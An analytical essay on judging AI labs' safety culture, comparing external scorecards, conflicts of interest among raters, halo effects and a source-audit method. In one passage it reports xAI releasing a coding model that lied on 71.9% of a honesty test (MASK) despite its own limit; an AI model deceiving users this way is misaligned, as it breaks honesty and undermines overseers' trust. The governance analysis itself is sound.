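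The study has a strength that SaferAI's lacks. Two of its authors independently scored every company on every indicator, 480 decisions in all, and agreed on 363 of them (75.6%). They call this substantial agreement, which seems generous for yes-or-no questions. If each scorer said yes 53% of the time, as in the final results, two people answering at random would still agree on about half. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic that corrects for chance agreement, would then be

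$$\kappa = \frac{0.756 - 0.502}{1 - 0.502} \approx 0.51$$

where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. By the usual rule of thumb, that is moderate. The whole group of authors settled the disagreements by discussion.

All 480 of the study's final scores are public, along with the reasons for them, and they are safer to use than the summary figures. For the security of model weights (the files that contain a trained model), the paper gives an average of 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Eleven companies scored 0 on this commitment and none of the other five scored more than 66.7%, so the average can't exceed 20.8%, and 17% must be the right figure. The study is a one-off, and its evidence stops at the end of 2024.

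Its method follows that of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual rating that Rishi Bommasani, a co-author, also helped create. According to Wang and colleagues, the index scores companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), the model's properties (such as its capabilities and risks), and its distribution and effects in society.

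Openness of this kind is loosely connected with safety culture. A lab that hides problems from the public may also hide them internally, but a lab can be frank about its training data and still punish dissent, and staff at a secretive lab may debate problems very well in private. The transparency index is more useful for detecting contamination in a new culture instrument. If the instrument's scores match the index as closely as they match a rating of how labs treat dissent, they probably reflect how much labs publish.

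### One person's scorecard

A single author runs AI Lab Watch. He rebuilt its scorecard from scratch, and readers can click on any row, column or cell for more detail. He also started a companion site on companies' tests for dangerous capabilities, having found almost no other analysis of them. SaferAI contrasts its own scorecard with others, including this one, that consider broader evidence such as safety research and system cards. Google DeepMind scores 20% and Meta 5% on AI Lab Watch, while SaferAI rates the two almost equally.

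A single well-informed rater can apply the same standards to every lab and notice things that a checklist misses. But nobody can separate his view of a lab from his habits as a rater, because there is no second rater to compare him with. He has expressed doubts about the scores himself and hasn't maintained the site since September 2025. A researcher with survey data from summer 2025 could still use the scores as a rough comparison. For a survey in late 2026, the site is more useful as a source of leads.

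### Trackers of kept and broken promises

A commitment tracker is a published record of which safety promises labs have kept. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, runs such trackers. They are a more promising way to assess safety culture than reading labs' safety frameworks, because the rater compares a promise with what the lab later did, and culture matters most when a rule becomes inconvenient.

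Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives a good example from xAI, whose framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Model Republic objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit.

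For a study of culture, the explanation is more revealing than the number. Somebody at xAI presumably noticed the 71.9%, and somebody decided that the limit applied to other models. Researchers use interviews to reconstruct this kind of episode, and here part of it is already public. The public part doesn't show whether anyone at the company objected.

Trackers can miss cases where a lab withdraws a promise before breaking it. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and according to SaferAI, Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks when it came out in July 2025. The final framework, published in August, did not include them, so a tracker that checks only the promises in force would record no breach.

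Withdrawn commitments also need interpretation. Model Republic considers Anthropic's revision of its framework the most important case because the company changed its own rules. Anthropic argues that risk depends on what every leading lab does and that a lab that slowed down alone would fall behind, which GovAI treats as the main justification for the change. SaferAI credits the company with explaining itself at length, which it says xAI and Google DeepMind failed to do when they weakened their own frameworks. Raters could count the revision as safety giving way to competition or as unusual candor. Either would be a judgment about culture, so a researcher using a tracker needs to know which events count as failures and who decides.

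*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is a useful companion to these ratings. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and describes what the frameworks have in common, such as conditions for halting development and arrangements for oversight. It gives no scores, so it can't serve as a criterion, but it can help a researcher check whether a 0% from SaferAI really means that a framework omits the topic being rated. Another candidate is a UC Berkeley risk-management assessment that covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, among others. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* dates the assessment to April 2026.

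### Which one to choose

The table compares the candidates.

| Rating | What it measures | Evidence | Who scores | Reasons published | Upkeep | Nearest item to culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Wording of safety frameworks | The frameworks alone | Two researchers, with two reviewers | Yes, for every score | Repeated since 2024, with a change of method | Speak-up culture |
| White House study | Disclosed action on 2023 promises | Companies' own publications to the end of 2024 | Two authors independently, then the group | Yes, for every score | One-off | Empowered trust and safety teams |
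| Transparency index | Openness about models | Disclosures about data, models and their use | Academic researchers | Yes | Annual | Willingness to disclose |
| AI Lab Watch | Safety practices in general | Public material, including research and system cards | One author | In part, through clickable cells | None since September 2025 | No separate culture score |
| Commitment trackers | Whether conduct matches promises | Policies set beside later releases | The tracker's staff | Case by case | Depends on the tracker | How a lab treats an inconvenient rule |

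Researchers should choose an item before choosing a scorecard. They should find the item closest to what their instrument measures, read the text behind each lab's score, and ask whether the lab could have earned the same points just by editing a document. If so, the item measures what the lab has promised or disclosed. If a staff survey gives a different result, the difference may reflect a gap between the lab's policy and its daily practice, which the survey is meant to detect.

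By this rule, commitment trackers are the best choice. They are particularly well suited to checking interviews and behavioral indicators, provided the indicators don't already count the same broken promises. SaferAI's speak-up scores come second. They are worth comparing with survey questions on whether people feel able to raise concerns, to see whether what a lab promises matches what its staff experience. None of the overall scores is a good criterion for culture.

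A rating that passes can still be unsuitable because of its date or the labs it covers. Researchers shouldn't compare a 2026 survey with scores for a framework that the lab has since replaced. SaferAI covers only five of the nine labs in the Summer 2026 Index, and the White House study covers four. When SaferAI did its scoring, Z.ai and Mistral had promised frameworks but hadn't published them, and Alibaba and DeepSeek hadn't promised any. Researchers should leave these four labs' scores blank, because a zero would treat a missing document as evidence of how people at those labs behave.

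## Checking who rates the labs, who pays them and what they campaign for

Groups that rate AI labs for free usually want something to change. The Future of Life Institute wants stricter rules for AI, and SaferAI wants labs to manage risk the way the nuclear and aviation industries do. These aims don't make their grades wrong, but a researcher who uses the grades as a criterion should know which way the rater is likely to err and whether such an error would change the result.

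Five checks cover most of this, and public documents go a long way towards answering them:

1. **Money.** Find the largest donors in the rater's accounts and tax filings, and look for labs, their founders and their investors.
2. **Ties.** List the jobs, shares, board seats and advisory work, past and present, that connect the rater's directors, staff and reviewers with the labs.
3. **Campaigns.** Collect the open letters, lobbying and advertising that the rater has organized, and ask whether high or low grades would help them.
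4. **Indicators.** Find out who chose the questions, and whether any of them reward a lab for cooperating or agreeing with the rater.
5. **Grades.** Find out who decides the final score and who picked those people.

### The institute's money and its ties to labs

The Future of Life Institute says on its *Finances* page that it accepts no money from big technology companies, governments or companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. It names Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI among those it refuses. Musk did fund its first grant program, shortly after its founding in 2014. Its largest donor "by far" is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* puts his 2021 gift at $665.8 million. The institute says Buterin has no role in its decisions, and EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation*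 reports that he says the same.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025, a single donor provided 99% of that year's revenue. The donor must be the Lightcone Foundation, which gave $45.2 million of the $45.4 million total. The institute's executive director sits on Lightcone's board, so nearly all the institute's income that year came from a related organization. The money may well be Buterin's, since part of his gift serves as an endowment, but the accounts don't show whether it came from him. All other contributions came to less than $40,000, so no lab could have bought much influence by donating that year.

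The institute also makes grants, including $26.7 million in 2025. A researcher should check its tax filings to see whether any grants went to a reviewer's employer or organization.

Two of the Future of Life Institute's five directors have had ties to labs it grades. Jaan Tallinn, a past donor, is a former investor director of DeepMind, according to SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*, a profile for a Singapore conference on AI. Longterm Wiki's *Jaan Tallinn* reports that he led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. A researcher should confirm this from a better source and check whether he still owns shares. The institute's *Our people* page also lists Victoria Krakovna as a director. She was a research scientist at Google DeepMind when she signed a public statement on AI risk in 2023.

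A skeptic could suspect that these ties helped Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which came first and third in the Summer 2026 Index. The directors don't set the grades, though, and the institute says they all follow the same conflict-of-interest policy. xAI got an F despite Musk's early funding.

### What the institute campaigns for

In early 2023, the institute called for a six-month pause on advanced AI research (The Decoder, *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*). In October 2025, it launched a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. The institute's press officer announced the launch (Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*), and Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call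 for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also credits the institute with organizing the statement. In February 2026, the institute began a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI rules. It spent $5.8 million on media and outreach in 2025, more than it spent on staff.

The Future of Life Institute presents the Index as support for these campaigns. In its *Annual Report 2024* (2026), the institute's leaders mention the first edition right after saying that events had confirmed their warnings about voluntary commitments. Low grades for the whole industry strengthen that argument.

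If the reviewers err, then, it is probably by being too harsh. Being equally harsh to every lab would lower all the scores without changing their order, except where several labs tied at the bottom of the scale. A researcher could mostly ignore this when comparing labs with one another, but not when judging whether a lab's culture is good or bad in absolute terms.

Harsher grading of labs that oppose regulation would change the ranking, and some of that harshness is built into the grading scale for Information Sharing. To earn an A, a lab has to advocate for stronger safety standards in public and to legislators. Messaging that actively undermines safety regulation earns an F. The evidence for this domain includes Anthropic's $20 million donation to a group that supports AI guardrails and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman's role in setting up a political group that opposes "burdensome regulation".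 Lobbying may be evidence of a company's priorities, but it is poor evidence of how managers react when engineers bring them bad news.

### The seven reviewers

The institute chooses the reviewers. It says it selected them for their expertise and for having no conflicts of interest, but its account of the selection doesn't define a conflict. A researcher should check the reviewers' public positions as well as any money they get from labs, because a reviewer who gets no lab money may still have taken a side.

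Several of the seven raters have campaigned on AI policy or backed public statements about AI risk. Sneha Revanur founded and leads Encode, a youth organization that campaigns for AI regulation. David Krueger initiated the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which Krakovna signed and which calls for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Stuart Russell and Sharon Li also signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety. Russell has also advised the institute and signed its superintelligence statement. Robert Trager regularly advises industry leaders, according to his biography in the Index, so a researcher would want to know which ones. The biographies of the other two, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng, mainly describe academic and research posts.

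The 2023 signatures don't clearly separate raters from labs, because many of the people under review also signed, including the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and two co-founders of xAI. The superintelligence statement separates the two groups more clearly, because nobody in the corporate leadership of the three top-ranked labs signed it, although Z.ai's chief executive did.

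The Future of Life Institute concedes that reviewers' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments". Its main safeguard is to average several reviewers' grades, which helps if their leanings differ but doesn't remove a leaning that most of them share.

### Two indicators about the institute itself

Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators concern a lab's dealings with the institute. One is whether the lab answered the institute's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed the superintelligence statement. In defining the second indicator, the institute describes the statement as an open letter backed by a broad coalition and doesn't say who organized it.

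There is a case for both, since answering a survey that the institute will publish is a form of openness, and endorsing the statement publicly commits a lab to restraint. But the institute is also rewarding labs for cooperating and agreeing with it, so it's worth working out how much this could matter.

If reviewers weigh the ten indicators equally, the pair's share of the overall score is

$$\frac{2}{10}\times\frac{1}{6}=\frac{1}{30}\approx 3.3\%$$

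and the most it can add is $4.3/30 \approx 0.14$ points, for a lab that goes from F to A+ on both. OpenAI leads Google DeepMind by 0.27, so the pair couldn't reverse their order. These two labs are also nearly identical on both indicators. Each answered the survey, and a handful of staff at each signed the statement without their leaders.

Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither. One indicator is worth a sixtieth of the overall score, so an advantage of 0.6 points on one indicator, less than the difference between an F and a D-, would account for the whole lead.

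xAI might also have received a passing grade if it had replied to the survey. It was 0.05 points short of a D-, and with equal weights, replying could have raised its score by up to 0.07 points.

However, reviewers choose their own weights, so the ceiling of 0.14 doesn't apply. If the pair counted for 38% of the domain, it could outweigh a gap of 0.27. If it counted for the whole domain, the maximum would be 0.72, the same as for reporting culture in its own domain.

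A researcher can get around this by dropping Information Sharing, the domain that contains the pair, and averaging the other five. The institute publishes only letter grades for the domains, so the result is a range. The table assumes that each letter covers the scores from its own value up to the next letter's. The last column gives the range when Existential Safety is dropped, since that is the domain where reviewers could most easily be accused of grading labs on their beliefs.

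| Lab | Published score | Without Information Sharing | Without Existential Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.45–2.53 | 2.85–2.93 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.14–2.20 | 2.40–2.48 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.81–1.87 | 2.15–2.21 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.24–1.32 | 1.44–1.58 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.80–0.86 | 0.92–1.06 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.78–0.84 | 0.90–1.04 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.52–0.58 | 0.64–0.78 |
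| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.20–0.26 | 0.26–0.40 |

The two indicators are a flaw in the design, but in either column they could affect only the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, whatever weights the reviewers used.

They don't enter the Governance and Accountability grade, which is another reason to prefer that grade for checking a culture instrument. That domain has a different outside influence, though. The institute researched the quality of whistleblowing policies with support from The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that helps people at labs who want to flag risks. The group knows the subject well and would probably hold labs to a high standard.

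### The critics' case

Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the Index's framework doesn't suit how the company develops models, according to a story published by NDTV. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute's board, replied that he was disappointed by the result and that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting an answer.

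Tegmark's reply explains why the reviewers had little information about Mistral, but it doesn't address the objection. The objection is fair for at least one indicator, which measures whether a lab prevents users from removing a model's safeguards through further training. Preventing this is much harder once users have their own copy of the model. The objection is weaker for the Index as a whole, because the three Chinese labs also release open models and all scored higher than Mistral. It matters little for a study of culture, because a company that releases open models can still publish the safety framework it promised in 2024 and protect whistleblowers.

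A broader complaint is that the reviewers mark down labs that don't share their view of extreme risk. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about extreme risk "distraction tactics" and thinks some large companies use them to lobby for rules that would shut out smaller competitors. The institute cites these remarks as evidence in the Information Sharing domain and criticizes Mistral's leaders for playing down frontier risk. Someone who agrees with Mensch would think Mistral lost points for holding a correct view.

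The institute answers that planning for existential risk has become a pressing need, and it cites leading researchers who agree. It also admits that the main governance frameworks don't explicitly cover the subject. Readers who reject the premise can use the last column of the table, where Mistral is still last. A halo effect is still possible, since a lab's views on extinction could also lower its governance grade.

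### SaferAI and G42

SaferAI has a more direct conflict of interest. In two footnotes to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it discloses that it helped write the safety framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. SaferAI then ranked that framework third of 12.

This could have raised G42's score without any favoritism. SaferAI's criteria come from a risk-management framework that its researchers helped write, so a company that takes their advice will tend to produce a document that meets the criteria. The advice may improve the document, but the score is no longer comparable with those of companies that had no such help.

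G42's scores are close to the median in three of the four dimensions. It scores 17% for risk identification (the median is 16%), 18% for risk analysis and evaluation (17%) and 24% for risk treatment (21%). In risk governance, it scores 38% against a median of 20%. If it had scored 20% there too, its overall score would be

$$\frac{17+18+24+20}{4}\approx 20\%$$

which would put it behind Meta and about level with Google DeepMind. G42 therefore owes its third place to the governance dimension, which also contains the culture criteria. It scored 90% for speak-up culture, tied with Anthropic for the highest score.

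In its defense, SaferAI is open about the tie and the reasons for its scores. It also gave G42 0% for risk culture, which is some evidence against favoritism. Someone with no connection to SaferAI could rescore G42's governance criteria, but leaving G42 out is simpler and doesn't affect a comparison with the Index, because G42 isn't one of the Index's nine labs. A researcher should also ask whether G42 paid for the help and who funds SaferAI.

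### Telling perceived bias from demonstrated bias

The evidence so far is of perceived bias, meaning a tie or interest that gives a reasonable person grounds for doubt. Bias is demonstrated when scores differ from what the same evidence would otherwise have earned, in the direction of the rater's interest. Showing this requires comparing ratings of the same thing where the rater's interest differs, which a list of donors can't do.

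Bond ratings offer evidence on whether who pays a rater affects its ratings. Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and they used to earn their money by selling ratings to investors. Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

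The Future of Life Institute refuses the labs' money, which removes one reason to rate them leniently, but it also campaigns against their conduct, which gives it a reason to rate them harshly. Leniency is a greater concern with the outside experts who test labs' models before release. The institute's reviewers noted that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer such testers payment, and the institute now asks labs in its survey about testers' financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependence on the lab. The same questions are worth asking about anyone who rates labs, including the institute.

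The institute could test its own panel in a similar way. It holds every reviewer's grades, so it could check whether reviewers who have campaigned on AI risk graded the same labs and domains more harshly than the others did. If the campaigners were harsher by the same amount everywhere, the labs' ranking would not change. If they were harsher mainly towards labs whose leaders dismiss extreme risk, including in domains where those views are irrelevant, that would be evidence of bias. The evidence would be weak, because on a panel of seven, one unusually strict reviewer could produce the same pattern.

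A stronger test would give new reviewers the same evidence with the labs' names removed. Many of the facts would still identify the lab, but the whistleblowing policies could probably be made anonymous. If the grades for those policies changed, something other than the text had influenced the original reviewers.

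## Finding the evidence that ratings and culture measures share

A rater with no stake in any lab can still agree with a culture instrument simply because both rely on the same news stories. If a story is wrong, both results are wrong. Researchers can find this circularity only by tracing the evidence for each result back to its original source, including any evidence that one rater borrowed from another.

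A researcher can find this kind of circularity only by tracing the evidence behind both the ratings and the culture measures. Raters borrow from one another, so the researcher has to look past the rating itself to the original sources.

### What lies behind the reporting-culture indicator

The Future of Life Institute looks for six kinds of evidence for Reporting Culture and Whistleblowing Track Record, the Index's closest indicator to safety culture. The table gives an example of each from the Summer 2026 edition. The institute doesn't sort its entries by kind, so the matches are approximate.

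| Kind of evidence | Example | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing cases | Alibaba dismissed an employee in 2021 after she publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault | Her own post, then the press |
| Non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms | A former Meta director faces a $50,000 fine each time she breaches her agreement | Press reports of an arbitration ruling |
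| Leaders' signals about dissent | Anthropic endorsed a California law that protects whistleblowers | The company's public endorsement |
| Third-party evidence of psychological safety | None for any lab | None |
| Leaks | Documents showed that xAI had asked more than 200 employees to record their faces to train its Grok models | Anonymous insiders, through Business Insider |
| Departures linked to safety | Staff resigned from OpenAI over safety | Carried over from earlier editions |

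Psychological safety means that people feel able to speak up without being punished for it. In its note on best practice, the institute asks for at least one anonymized staff survey in which 70% or more agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear". No lab's entry cites such a survey. The reviewers' evidence on reporting culture was therefore almost entirely press coverage and companies' public statements, which anyone building a culture measure could also find.

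Much of this evidence is also only loosely related to AI safety. The institute describes seven disputes and leaks, and three of them began with complaints about a manager's or client's personal misconduct. Two of those three come from Google's British sales staff and its cloud business. These two cases may show how Google treats people who complain, but a survey of Google DeepMind's researchers could give a very different result and still be accurate.

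An instrument based on behavioral indicators would probably count most of the same things as the institute. Without a lab's cooperation, a researcher can't see internal records such as near misses and missed audits. That leaves who left, who sued, what leaked, what people had to sign and what the chief executive said about it, which is nearly the institute's list.

The overlap also has an innocent source, since most people who write about safety culture describe it in similar terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* takes its criteria from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which treats speaking up without fear as a key element of culture and whistleblowing as a key feature of speaking up. *Affirmative safety* (2024) notes that nuclear safety-culture assessments examine leaders' commitment, communication and systems for reporting risks, and suggests that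 AI developers might have to score well on similar independent assessments.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also has a list, in its measure on promoting a healthy risk culture, and the institute prints an extract from that measure beside its own evidence. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the signs of such a culture include regular reminders of the whistleblower policy and freedom to challenge decisions internally. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, adds the tone leaders set and reporting channels that staff use and where reports get a proper response.

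An instrument and its criterion should cover the same trait, or there would be no point in comparing them. The overlap becomes a problem when they also use the same observations. For example, engineers might report in a survey whether anyone answers their safety reports, while a reviewer grades the lab on court cases. These two measures cover the same concept but share very little evidence. They would share more if the survey score also counted the court cases.

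### How material passes between raters

Comparing an instrument with several scorecards may not solve the problem, because some scorecards use others as inputs. The Future of Life Institute discloses what it borrows from other scorecards.

SaferAI contributed the most to the Index. The four indicators in the Safety Frameworks domain come from its assessment of company frameworks, and it also gave the institute the evidence for them, though the institute's reviewers did all the scoring. AI Lab Watch's list of labs' technical safety research is used for one of the four indicators in the Existential Safety domain, and the institute added newer papers and labs that the list didn't cover. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's help with whistleblowing policies affects one of the four indicators in the Governance and Accountability domain.

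If reviewers weigh indicators equally, the part of the overall score that draws on these three groups is

$$\frac{1}{6}+\frac{1}{24}+\frac{1}{24}=\frac{1}{4}.$$

Agreement with both SaferAI's ratings and the Index is therefore weaker support for an instrument than two independent confirmations would be. This overlap matters most for the Safety Frameworks grade, where the evidence is largely the same, and less for the Governance grade, which uses neither SaferAI's material nor AI Lab Watch's.

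*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* has a weaker link in the other direction, since it cites AI Lab Watch and the Index as related ratings. SaferAI scored the text of the frameworks, so its scores need not depend on either rating, but its raters knew that others had already graded many of the same companies.

Editions of the Index also overlap. For six of the nine labs, the Summer 2026 entry on reporting culture repeats material from the Winter 2025 edition, and of those six, only OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have new cases. The institute found nothing to report for the other three labs, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. If an instrument agrees with both editions, the second agreement therefore adds little evidence that it is accurate.

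An instrument's own results can also end up in the rating. The National Academies committee that wrote about the US Federal Aviation Administration's safety culture had not seen the agency's leaked staff survey but cited press accounts of it. The same could easily happen with a lab. If a lab announced a good score on a new culture survey, the Index's reviewers would be right to use it, because the institute wants third-party evidence of psychological safety. A researcher who then compared the survey with the lab's grade would be comparing it partly with its own results.

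### How shared reputation inflates agreement

Some simple algebra shows how large the effect can be. Let $C$ be a lab's true safety culture and $S$ its public reputation, meaning what someone who followed the news would believe about it. Let $X$ be the lab's score on a culture instrument and $Y$ its outside rating. Suppose that

$$X = 0.4C + 0.7S + e_X$$

$$Y = 0.3C + 0.8S + e_Y$$

where $e_X$ and $e_Y$ are random errors, unrelated to each other and to everything else. All four main variables are standardized (rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1), and $C$ and $S$ are uncorrelated. The weights are invented, but they describe a believable situation in which both measures pick up some culture and a lot of reputation.

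The correlation between standardized variables equals their covariance. When the two equations are multiplied together, every product of unrelated variables averages out to zero, which leaves

$$r_{XY} = (0.4)(0.3) + (0.7)(0.8) = 0.12 + 0.56 = 0.68.$$

Reputation contributes 0.56 (82%) of the 0.68 correlation and culture contributes only 0.12, though most researchers would be pleased with 0.68. The instrument's correlation with culture itself is 0.4, so culture accounts for 16% of the variation in its scores.

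If the researcher could hold reputation constant, comparing only labs with the same public image, the correlation would be

$$r_{XY\cdot S} = \frac{0.68 - (0.7)(0.8)}{\sqrt{(1-0.7^2)(1-0.8^2)}} = \frac{0.12}{\sqrt{0.51 \times 0.36}} \approx 0.28.$$

Now take a better instrument, perhaps a confidential survey, that reflects culture with a weight of 0.7 and reputation with a weight of 0.2. Its correlation with the same rating is

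$$(0.3)(0.7) + (0.8)(0.2) = 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.37.$$

This instrument is much more accurate but agrees much less with the rating. A researcher who chose between the two instruments by their agreement with the Index would pick the less accurate one. With reputation held constant, the more accurate instrument agrees more, at about 0.36 against 0.28 for the other.

### What happened when others tried to subtract the halo

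The obvious response is to measure reputation and subtract its effect. Researchers have tried something similar with companies and countries, using more data than anyone has on AI labs.

*Fortune* magazine publishes annual ratings of how much people in business admire large American companies, and management researchers have often used them to measure reputation. Brown and Perry (1994), in *Removing the Financial Performance Halo From Fortunes Most Admired Companies*, showed that a company's previous financial results heavily influence its rating. They argued that researchers must remove this halo before using the ratings for anything else, and offered a method for doing so. A common correction is to predict each company's rating from its past results and subtract that prediction from the actual rating.

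Judgments of culture are especially prone to this halo effect. In the American Management Association's *Blinded by the Halo Effect*, the management professor Phil Rosenzweig says that leadership and corporate culture are hard to measure separately from a company's performance, so observers infer them from it. *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance* (Rosenzweig, 2007) gives Dell as an example. *Fortune* ranked the computer maker first among the world's most admired companies in February 2005. Two years later its results had slumped, and *Business Week* was explaining that it had "succumbed to complacency". It seems likelier that the slump changed how people described Dell's culture than that the culture decayed so fast. Raters could likewise judge a lab's culture more favorably because it has a popular new model.

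The dispute over country ratings shows how hard the halo effect is to measure. Daniel Kaufmann and two colleagues at the World Bank combine surveys and expert assessments into six indicators of governance. Marcus Kurtz and Andrew Schrank objected that such ratings rise when an economy has just had a few good years, whether or not the government has improved. In *Conceptualizing and Measuring Institutions*, they call these indicators arguably the best possible case for measuring governance by perceptions, and argue that if even these are unconvincing, the whole approach needs rethinking.

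Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2006), in *Growth and Governance*, first repeated their critics' analysis for all six indicators in each of seven years. In 32 of these 42 regressions, countries that had grown faster over the previous two years had significantly better ratings. They then made two small changes. They used the logarithm of income per person, as is standard, and replaced a scarce measure of education with secondary-school enrollment, which let them include about 150 countries instead of about 100. After these changes, faster growth went with significantly better ratings in only six regressions and significantly worse ratings in seven. The other 29 showed no clear link.

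Kaufmann and colleagues also calculated that, if their critics' original analysis were right, the halo would explain between 1.6% and 5.6% of the differences between countries in government effectiveness, depending on the year. That is far less than reputation's share in the invented weights above. This is a fair reason not to assume that every expert rating is mostly halo. But they were defending their own indicators, and they tested for only one kind of halo, from recent growth.

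Another part of their defense is less convincing as a model for AI labs. They point out that business executives' views of government effectiveness correlate at about 0.75 with the World Bank's and African Development Bank's assessments, and at 0.7 with a survey of ordinary people in 23 African countries. This is good evidence against a bias peculiar to executives, but it can't rule out an error that all these groups share because they watched the same economy boom.

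The drop from 32 to six is the most useful figure in this dispute for a study of AI labs, because it shows that two reasonable choices about the analysis nearly erased the result, even with 100 or more countries. With only nine labs, a useful estimate is nearly impossible. The correlation of 0.28 from the example would have a rough 95% confidence interval from about −0.53 to 0.82, and the researcher would still have to decide how to measure reputation. It is better to remove the shared evidence before calculating anything.

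### A source audit, step by step

The audit needs a spreadsheet and some patience:

1. For every item in the instrument and every indicator in the rating, write down the event, document or person that the evidence came from.
2. Put both lists in one table and mark each instrument item whose source the raters also had.
3. Drop the marked items.
4. Rescore every lab on what is left, and keep the old scores for comparison.
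5. Fill the gaps with private evidence where possible.
6. Fix the instrument's scores before the next rating appears.

The first step takes the longest because a news story is rarely the original source. The Index cites the BBC on the arbitration ruling against Meta's former director and the *Guardian* on her lawyer's complaint that he can't promote her book either. Both articles cover the same dispute, so an instrument that cites a third article about it is still using the same evidence.

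Tracing the event also catches errors that the ratings and the culture measure could share. In one of the Google cases, an employee told a London tribunal that the company had retaliated against her for reporting a manager. The judge later dismissed all three of her claims. The institute records both the allegation and the dismissal, but a researcher who had stopped at the first story would have counted a case of retaliation that the tribunal rejected.

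In the second step, it's enough that the raters *had* the evidence, since nobody outside can tell which facts moved a grade.

For example, suppose an instrument has eight items that count equally, and the researcher has used it to score three imaginary labs from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). The rating is the Index's governance grade, which in this example ranks Lab A first, Lab B second and Lab C third.

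| Instrument item | Source | Did the raters have it? | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation cases | Press and courts | Yes, drop | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Terms that silence leavers | Press and company statements | Yes, drop | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Leaders' remarks about critics | Interviews and posts | Yes, drop | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Departures over safety | Press and posts | Yes, drop | 7 | 4 | 4 |
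| Leaks | Press | Yes, drop | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Would your manager delay a launch over a doubt? | Confidential staff survey | No, keep | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| What happened when someone last questioned an evaluation? | Confidential interviews | No, keep | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| How quickly do safety reports get an answer? | Internal records | No, keep | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| **Average of all eight** | | | **7.0** | **5.5** | **3.5** |
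| **Average of the three kept** | | | **5.0** | **7.0** | **4.0** |

The full instrument ranks the labs in the same order as the rating. Once the audit drops the five items that could have come from the same newspapers as the rating, Lab B moves ahead of Lab A, so the match at the top depended entirely on those items. Lab C is last either way, which modestly supports its low grade.

The last item is a borderline case. The institute rates whistleblowing policies partly on whether they promise to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. In the Summer 2026 edition, OpenAI scored 10 out of 10 for both promises, while Anthropic scored 0 for both. An instrument item would overlap with the rating if it gave credit for the promise, but not if it measured how long people actually waited, provided the lab hasn't published those figures.

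Lab B isn't necessarily the better lab, because an average of three items is less reliable than an average of eight, and private evidence is also subject to the halo effect. According to CFO, a finance magazine, Rosenzweig cites a 2003 study by University of Maryland researchers in which companies' financial performance predicted employee satisfaction better than satisfaction predicted performance. Staff at Lab B may be praising their managers because the company's valuation has just doubled, and press coverage may also influence their answers. Questions about particular events, such as whether anyone on the respondent's team has delayed a launch in the past year, are probably less prone to this bias than questions about what the company is like.

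### Where private evidence could come from

An existing survey could serve as a starting point. *Psychological Safety Culture Survey* (Sexton, 2025) reports on the measurement properties of one from a Duke University center, with scales for teamwork climate, safety climate, readiness for quality improvement and local leadership. Researchers would have to adapt the questions to AI labs and check that they still work there.

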